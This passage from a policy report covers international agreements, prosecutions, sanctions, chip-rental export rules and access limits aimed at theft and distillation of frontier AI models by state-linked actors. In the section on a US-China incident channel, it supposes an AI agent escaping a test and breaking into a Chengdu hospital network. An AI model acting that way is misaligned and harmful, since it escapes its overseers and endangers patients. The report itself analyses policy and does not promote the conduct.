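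The timing suggests that pressure did more than the promise to reduce the hacking. If Chinese officials cut back in the summer of 2015 to avoid sanctions, the deal formalized a decision they had already made. It may still have helped by letting Xi change course without appearing to give in to a threat. FireEye's figures can't separate these effects, because the indictments, the reforms, the sanctions threat and the deal all came within about two years.

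By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its commitment. In March the US Trade Representative reported that the thefts had continued, and the Trump administration used the investigation to justify tariffs. In November Rob Joyce of the NSA said China was well outside the agreement. The most detailed accusation came in December, when prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking for a group called APT10 in association with the Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other businesses' computers and used those companies' access to reach their customers. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated China's commitment.

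China rejected the accusation, and no court has tried the two men. The indictment is fairly good evidence that intrusions for a Chinese agency continued after 2015, because it lists names, methods and dates. Whether the intrusions broke the promise also depends on who was meant to benefit from the stolen files, and intrusions into technology companies could serve commercial or intelligence aims.

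The 2015 wording would cover very little in the AI cases. Beijing allegedly knew about the distillation campaigns, but that would not amount to conducting or supporting them, and prosecutors have not proved that the state was involved in Ding's theft. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group would be covered only if the group meant to help Chinese businesses, which Anthropic has not shown.

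### The UN's eleven norms

In July 2015, experts from only 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on the UN's eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report, in a resolution adopted without a vote. In 2021, a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus. Iran distanced itself from parts of that group's report but did not block it.

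Consensus at the UN means no state formally objected. North Korea therefore accepted the norms without signing anything or explaining how it would follow them.

Five of the norms bear most directly on supply chains, infrastructure and the hackers a government tolerates.

| What states should do | A case it might cover | Why a state could dispute it |
|---|---|---|
| not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | a North Korean in China who worked through Matthew Knoot's laptop farm | China can deny knowing about him, and a fraud may not count as such an act |
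| not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law | the attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 | Russia can deny responsibility |
| help another state, on request, when its critical infrastructure is under attack | an intrusion that threatens a data centre's power supply | the norm covers only "appropriate" requests |
| take reasonable steps to protect supply chains, and try to prevent hidden harmful functions | the malicious code in axios | nobody has defined "reasonable steps" |
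| report software flaws responsibly and share the fixes | a flaw that an AI model discovers | spy agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use |

Each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. Britain has included data centres since September 2024, so it could invoke the norm if hackers shut one down. An AI company's research computers are less clearly covered, because the norm is about services to the public.

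The list leaves out spying because the countries that negotiated the norms all gather intelligence abroad, and international law has no general ban on doing so in peacetime. The infrastructure norm applies when an operation causes damage or stops something from working. Copying a model's weights leaves the original running, so the theft doesn't violate that norm. As far as the public evidence shows, Russia's reading of Microsoft executives' email didn't violate it either.

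Preparation for sabotage falls between spying and an attack. An intruder who hides in a power company's network without disrupting it has not yet done any damage. The United States accuses China of gaining this kind of access for use in a crisis. The same access could also serve ordinary spying, so the victim has to judge the intruder's intentions before deciding whether China has broken a norm or is only preparing to break one.

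The norms have some value even without penalties. A government that accuses Russia of attacking a power grid can cite a rule Russia accepted, which makes it easier for other countries to support the accusation. But CSIS found that some states routinely ignore the norms, which is a reason not to rely on them for protection. In July 2025, UN members agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent forum, which can discuss the norms but can't investigate a breach.

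### The UN convention on cybercrime

Russia proposed a global treaty on cybercrime, and the General Assembly began the process in 2019 over American and European objections. It adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, as did Britain and the EU, but the United States did not. The treaty takes effect 90 days after 40 states have ratified it, and a state that has only signed doesn't yet have to carry out its provisions.

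Unlike the norms, the convention will legally bind the states that ratify it. Those states must make it a crime to break into computers, intercept data or interfere with systems, and must help each other investigate. The duties concern crimes by private people and companies. No article forbids a government's intelligence service from hacking abroad.

In the Norland example, where five hackers steal a foreign developer's weights, the convention would help if the hackers were ordinary criminals. Norland would have to preserve the evidence if the developer's country asked it to. If Norland refused to extradite the hackers because they were its citizens, it would have to send the case to its own prosecutors on request. But a government protecting the hackers could open an investigation and then close it for insufficient evidence. If the hackers were military officers, Norland could refuse to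 cooperate on the grounds that doing so would harm its sovereignty or security.

Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, object mainly to the convention's surveillance powers. States can collect and share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the suspect didn't use a computer. If a country punishes insulting its president with five years in prison, its police could ask another country for a critic's messages. The other country may refuse if it believes the request is meant to punish someone's political opinions, so the critic's protection depends on whether that government chooses to refuse.

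During the negotiations, Iran asked for a vote to delete a paragraph that says the convention doesn't permit the suppression of human rights. Russia and North Korea voted in favour, but the proposal failed by 102 votes to 23. The vote adds credibility to the critics' worry about how some members will use the convention.

Security researchers also object that the convention doesn't require states to exempt people who break into a system in good faith to find its flaws. A country could therefore prosecute someone for the kind of testing that AI developers need.

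### The AI declarations from Bletchley and New Delhi

In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, along with the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the EU. Russia, Iran and North Korea did not sign. The signatories expressed particular concern about the risks of frontier models in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed to work together to identify such risks. They put most of the responsibility for safety on developers. They promised nothing about their own hacking, so Chinese theft of an American model would not have broken the declaration.

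Far more countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes China, Russia, Iran and the United States, but not North Korea. Its 92 entries are 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. News reports give different totals because countries kept joining. UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence* gives the first count, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the count three days after the summit's text came out.

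In the declaration's paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", the endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", along with industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policies. They add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The most concrete item is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practices that anyone can use. The paragraph does not commit the endorsers to defend models or to refrain from stealing them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is about two pages long.

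According to UNN, critics found the declaration too general to protect the public. Its generality also made so many endorsements possible. The United States, Israel and Iran all endorsed it, and by the end of the month they were at war. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates, another endorser. This did not breach the declaration, which does not cover attacks on data centres.

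### The US-China channel and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. President Trump ruled out much sharing of technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

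Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that, under the plan, the United States and China would warn each other directly of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped this would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

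The channel could help after an accident. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital network in Chengdu, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and might blame the NSA. A quick call from Washington, with the agent's records and instructions for stopping it, could protect the hospital and prevent retaliation. China might not believe the explanation, since an American spy agency caught in the network could offer the same one. The channel would help much less with deliberate theft, because a government has no reason to warn the victim of its own operation.

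By mid-November the channel was still not working. Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA. A call between two ministers may be enough when both are available and know whom to ask. A working channel would also need staff on duty at night and an agreed list of what counts as serious.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides also promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough.

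The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" can be read loosely. An officer who approves a hacking campaign once and lets AI agents run it for a month is arguably involved, and a campaign to steal trade secrets is hardly a major military operation.

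Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was a change of tone from September, when Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". At a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

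These announcements concerned accidents and military use. Neither government changed its position on theft. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them, and argued that the best defence was for American developers to stay ahead.

### Accusations against the United States

A promise to refrain would also bind American agencies, which China, Russia and Iran accuse of many of the same things. The evidence for these accusations varies in quality as much as the evidence for accusations against the three countries.

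The best-documented case involves Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel published documents, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, showing that the agency had broken into Huawei's servers. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked with China's army, and hoped to spy on foreign customers through the company's equipment. According to Der Spiegel, it also obtained the source code of some products. Because the documents are the NSA's own, they are stronger evidence than almost any accusation from a victim. US officials replied that they don't give foreign companies' secrets to American companies. If that is true, the 2015 understanding would have allowed the whole operation.

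In December 2024 CNCERT, China's national team for responding to cyberattacks, accused the United States of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations, one of which designs advanced materials. It later published technical reports describing the attackers' methods, internet addresses and working hours. Such details can help other defenders but don't by themselves show which government, if any, was responsible.

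In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security said the NSA had spent years breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, first through employees' phones and later with 42 specialised tools. Power grids, banks and communications networks depend on accurate time, so sabotage there could breach the UN norm on infrastructure. The ministry alleged that the attack could have caused disruption but said it had stopped it. CNCERT published a technical analysis that compared some of the tools with ones that leaks had linked to the NSA. That comparison is better evidence of who was responsible than an internet address, although anyone can copy a leaked tool.

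The Chinese accusation closest to AI theft concerns DeepSeek. In January 2025, as its R1 model became famous, the company restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. The Chinese security company QiAnXin said that attempts to guess users' passwords had come from American IP addresses. The location of those addresses is very weak evidence of American state involvement.

Only part of Russia's best-known recent accusation is well supported. In June 2023 the FSB said that the NSA had infected several thousand iPhones, including those of foreign diplomats, and that Apple had helped. On the same day the Russian security company Kaspersky reported spyware on its own employees' iPhones. Its researchers later documented four previously unknown flaws that the attackers had used, and other experts could check that work. But Kaspersky didn't attribute the attack to any government,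 Apple denied helping the NSA, and the FSB published no evidence that it had.

Iran can point to Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged about 1,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Journalists who spoke to American officials attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it. The operation took place before the UN norms were adopted. American developers now fear similar sabotage of the cooling or power supply of an AI data centre.

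A new agreement banning the United States and China from stealing each other's model weights would bar the NSA from trying to copy unreleased Chinese models, even to find out whether they could help China's army. The United States might well refuse, and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying. A promise not to sabotage each other's data centres in peacetime would be easier to monitor because the victim would notice the disruption, though it would still have to establish who caused it.

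## Prosecutions, sanctions and access limits

A government can charge a hacker, freeze a company's money or stop it from renting chips without relying on voluntary commitments. AI companies can choose their customers, and governments can help AI companies defend themselves. Most of these measures make an attack more expensive or less useful. They therefore tend to affect companies and contractors, who have money and careers to lose, more than spies who act on orders.

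### Criminal charges

US prosecutors have had most success against people inside the United States, such as Linwei Ding and the hosts of North Korean laptop farms. Hackers in Russia or China are usually safe from arrest at home, but an indictment makes it risky for them to travel. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, while he was on holiday in Milan, and Italy has since extradited him to the United States. US prosecutors allege that he belonged to the Chinese hacking group Silk Typhoon and took part in the mass hack of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021 (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

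Most research on deterrence concerns ordinary crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. If this is also true of hackers, a longer maximum sentence would do almost nothing to deter someone who never leaves China. An arrest in Milan could strongly deter a contractor or an AI researcher who wants to attend conferences and work abroad. It would probably have less effect on a military officer, who may have no choice about the mission.

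There is little evidence on whether prosecutions deter state hackers. Chinese intrusions fell from mid-2014, after charges against five army officers, but China came under other pressures at about the same time. Prosecuting laptop-farm hosts hasn't visibly reduced the number of North Korean workers. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of indictments on state hacking, and doing so would be difficult because the most successful break-ins stay hidden and governments usually try several measures at once.

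Courts can also authorise action against the machines attackers use. Many Chinese groups now hide behind networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. Private companies often run these networks. In 2024 the United States announced a court-authorised takedown of one of them, Raptor Train, which had more than 60,000 devices at its peak. The attackers can build another, but that takes time and money. Uren wants the authorities to take down such networks more often.

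It is less clear whether prosecutors could charge anyone for distillation. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) suggests that the main US anti-hacking law may fit better than trade secret law, because the copiers allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of CSIS proposed that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. That would let AI companies define the crime through their terms. A start-up that trained a small model on answers it had paid for could face prosecution. A law limited to distillation under false identities would avoid most of this problem and still cover the conduct that Anthropic describes.

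An arrest can also harm the country that makes it. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at the request of the United States. China detained two Canadians days later and held them for almost three years, until US prosecutors reached a deal with Meng that let her go home.

### Sanctions and trade blacklists

Sanctions don't require an arrest or a trial. If the Commerce Department puts a company on its Entity List, American suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology, and the department will probably deny it. The Treasury's blocking sanctions are harsher. They freeze any assets under US control and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Foreign banks often refuse to deal with the target too, for fear of losing access to the dollar.

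In September 2026 CNN reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened to use both measures against Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft. He wrote that such steps "will be on the table". No publicly known designation over distillation had followed by late November.

In 2025 a committee of several government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department didn't add them, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). By June 2026 the department had added no company from any country since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The decision on DeepSeek makes the administration's threats less convincing, because it shows that concern about the consequences can stop the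 administration from acting.

On 23 November the department blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The department cited the risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the department described no specific violation by Apex, and that Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba has promised to use every legal avenue against the listing. In October it won a first ruling against a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's army.

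Z.AI's case offers some evidence of what putting a company on the Entity List achieves. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. US agencies now accuse it of having copied American models' reasoning by mid-2026. If they are right, the listing didn't stop the copying, which requires accounts rather than imported goods. But Z.AI was listed for a different reason, so it couldn't have got off the list by not copying American models. A listing that would be lifted when the copying stopped would be a better test of whether listings deter copying.

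Companies can also evade a listing. Just Security reports that the risk intelligence company Kharon has documented Chinese technology companies setting up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The US extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended that rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Congress is considering a bill specifically about distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later. At the end of April, The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), listed votes by the full House and the Senate as pending. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

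The bill would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and make the companies on it eligible for the Entity List and blocking sanctions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the potential targets. The US government can already impose these penalties, so the bill's main effect would be to make officials investigate and publish their findings. Officials would also have to identify any foreign government agencies that materially helped the copiers, which might produce better evidence of state involvement than the current claim that the state was "likely" aware.

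The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the version Huizenga introduced, defines its terms broadly. A "model extraction attack" includes using false credentials and also training on a model's answers against the terms of service, even under one's real name. Officials could infer the purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of the questions. An "entity of concern" includes any foreign company that attempts such an attack, so a French start-up that broke Anthropic's terms in this way could qualify.

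The definition of an attack centres on querying a model, so it doesn't clearly cover a hacker who copies the model's weights. An existing sanctions order on hacking would suit that case better.

Few companies may face penalties in practice. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities" and estimates that carrying it out will cost $35 million by 2031.

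Just Security proposes that the government increase pressure gradually, first by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The government would then stop American cloud companies from renting them chips for training, and sanction individual executives and the resellers who supply false accounts. It would block the three companies altogether only if the copying continued. At each step it would say what they had to do to get the penalties lifted.

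The biggest danger of full sanctions is retaliation by China, which dominates the processing of rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons, and has already restricted their export. Full sanctions would also disrupt businesses that have built Chinese models into their products. These risks make the resellers a better first target than the large AI companies. The resellers matter less to Beijing, though they can reopen under another name.

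### Chips rented in other countries

US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but apparently not from renting them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to computing power on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the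 rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of such companies and middlemen who train models for them.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, its operator must get a licence, and operators that already do so have 90 days. Suppliers must ask data centre operators who owns their customers. If an operator won't answer, the supplier can't claim ignorance, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

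The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

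A cluster of 750 H100s is far too small for a large training run today, but it is still useful. DeepSeek reported training V3 in about 2.8 million GPU-hours on similar chips, which would take 750 of them about five months. The cluster could also run a stolen model. A one-terabyte set of weights fits in the memory of 16 H100s, so 750 could run more than 40 copies, enough for a team of hackers but not for millions of customers. The rule counts chips in linked data centres together, but a company that rented 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres would seem to stay below the limit. It couldn't easily use them all for a single training run, but it could run models in all five.

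The rule may not survive a lawsuit. The department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its export rules. It had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now argues that its October 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, so companies that relied on the earlier advice could have been breaking the law for years.

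The export rule also burdens allies. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, wherever the computing power ends up. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, which gives them an advantage over local cloud companies. The rule adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for approved companies. Singapore and the Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States shortly before the rule.

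Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule abolished an export control on the weights of advanced models. That control came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. Its removal probably makes little difference to theft, since thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

Some evidence suggests that chip controls slow Chinese developers down. Uren writes that DeepSeek released its V4 model late, after it failed to train the model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek says V4 is three to six months behind the best models. But the controls don't keep out every chip. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

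Chip controls can also make theft more attractive. A company short of chips gains more from software secrets like Google's and from distillation, which saves computing power by copying a rival model's answers. Just Security describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese companies have adapted to the controls. Tighter controls therefore increase the need for good security at American developers, though this doesn't make the controls a mistake.

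### Limits on who can use a model

AI companies can refuse customers without waiting for a government to act. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and other excluded countries to any company, wherever it is located, that is more than half owned by companies from those countries. Developers can enforce such bans by checking internet addresses, payment cards, identity documents and company records.

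The main weakness of access limits is resale. In September, US agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", in which a reseller opens accounts in permitted countries, pays the developer and passes on requests from people who could not open an account themselves. Even if the developer checks the reseller's documents carefully, it may know nothing about the person sending the requests. When Anthropic banned accounts that it suspected of distillation, new ones replaced them within hours.

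Identity checks can still make copying more expensive. If a reseller could set up an account for $20, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. If stricter checks raised the cost per account to $200, the total would have been $4.8 million, or 30 cents per exchange. A large company might still pay this, but a small criminal group probably wouldn't. Both account costs are guesses, and the North Korean job schemes suggest that stolen identities are easy to get.

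Bans on whole countries also push legitimate users to resellers. A programmer in Shanghai who only wants Claude to correct her code has to buy access from the same networks as people trying to copy the model, and her requests help hide theirs. H.R. 8283 would allow sanctions against foreign companies that knowingly sell such access, but it exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression.

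Restricting a single dangerous ability to a few customers is easier to enforce, because a developer can investigate a few hundred organisations much more thoroughly than ten million accounts and can notice when one of them starts behaving strangely. In September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model to the public in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers.

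But the restriction also excludes most defenders. A bank with a large security team may get access and find the flaws in its systems, while a small hospital with the same software has to wait. Each approved tester adds another place where an intruder or a bribed employee could get at the model. And the restriction helps only until open-weight models catch up.

### Government help to developers

RAND doubts that developers can reach SL5 by themselves. Cost is one reason. Another is that companies can't intercept a foreign spy agency's messages, look up a job applicant in intelligence files, or legally break into an attacker's servers.

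Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign agency has recruited a technician who services the cooling system at an AI data centre. The developer's monitoring may detect nothing unusual until the technician plugs a device into a machine he isn't supposed to touch. A warning would let the developer cancel the technician's access the same day. But the warning is classified, so the NSA can give it only to someone with a security clearance, who may not be allowed to tell colleagues why the technician has to leave.

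The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance, after a national deterrence strategy. The proposals also include official vetting of staff who have access to sensitive AI capabilities. The experts ranked specifications for the highest standard of simulated attack second for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for a company that sells such tests, so RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether this had influenced the recommendations.

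The US government has accepted parts of this programme in principle. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre where companies and agencies could share information about threats to AI, and for cooperation with developers against hackers and insiders. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation themselves. In October two members of Congress introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry on voluntary standards for detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill sets no deadline for developing the standards.

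Uren is sceptical of information sharing and best practices, which he compares to the ineffective measures the United States used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He argues that they are reasonable steps, but that AI is too valuable for them to make Chinese companies give up. His objection is less convincing when the information shared is specific, because a classified warning about one technician can stop a theft whatever the attacker's motive.

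Secrecy is a more serious problem. If a developer's defences depend on classified information, outsiders can't judge whether those defences are adequate or whether the government has exaggerated the threat. US security clearances normally require citizenship, which many of the best AI researchers in the United States don't have. Vetting everyone would bring back screening by origin, this time officially. Vetting only the few dozen people who can copy the weights would do much less harm.

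Official help could also give the state more control over AI. An agency that guards a model learns what the model can do. It could press the developer to delay a release or build something for the agency, and a developer that relies on the agency's warnings would find it hard to refuse. Congress could reduce this danger by assigning the protection of models to an agency that doesn't buy or use them, and by requiring both sides to publish the terms of their agreement.

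Rivals may also see a heavily guarded AI laboratory as a weapons programme and respond with one of their own. Chinese state media already cite reports that Anthropic helps the NSA with hacking. Deterrence is also risky. If the United States announced exactly how it would punish the theft of a frontier model, a president might have to start a confrontation without being sure who was responsible, but Beijing might not believe a vaguer threat. Purely defensive help, such as warnings, vetting and testing, is the least risky kind because it threatens nobody and works even if deterrence fails.

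### What each measure can affect

None of these measures would have stopped the Iranian drones, so the table covers only theft, copying, hacking and misuse.

| Measure | Attackers it can affect | What it helps to protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | insiders and helpers in the United States; hackers who travel | weights, algorithmic secrets, company networks | officers who stay at home |
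| Takedowns of hijacked devices | groups that hide behind them | any system connected to the internet | attackers can build new networks |
| Entity List | companies that need American technology | chips; model outputs, if the company fears a listing | new subsidiaries; false accounts still work |
| Blocking sanctions | companies, executives and resellers with business abroad | model outputs, algorithmic secrets | retaliation by China |
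| Chip rule | companies that rent computing power abroad | none directly, but stolen weights and secrets become less useful | smuggling; small or unconnected data centres |
| Regional bans and identity checks | copiers and hackers who use ordinary accounts | model outputs; deployed models against misuse | resellers and stolen identities |
| Restricted release | hackers who would otherwise rent the model | the strongest hacking skills | theft; open-weight models that catch up |
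| Government help | foreign spy agencies, insiders | weights, algorithmic secrets, training systems | secrecy and state control |
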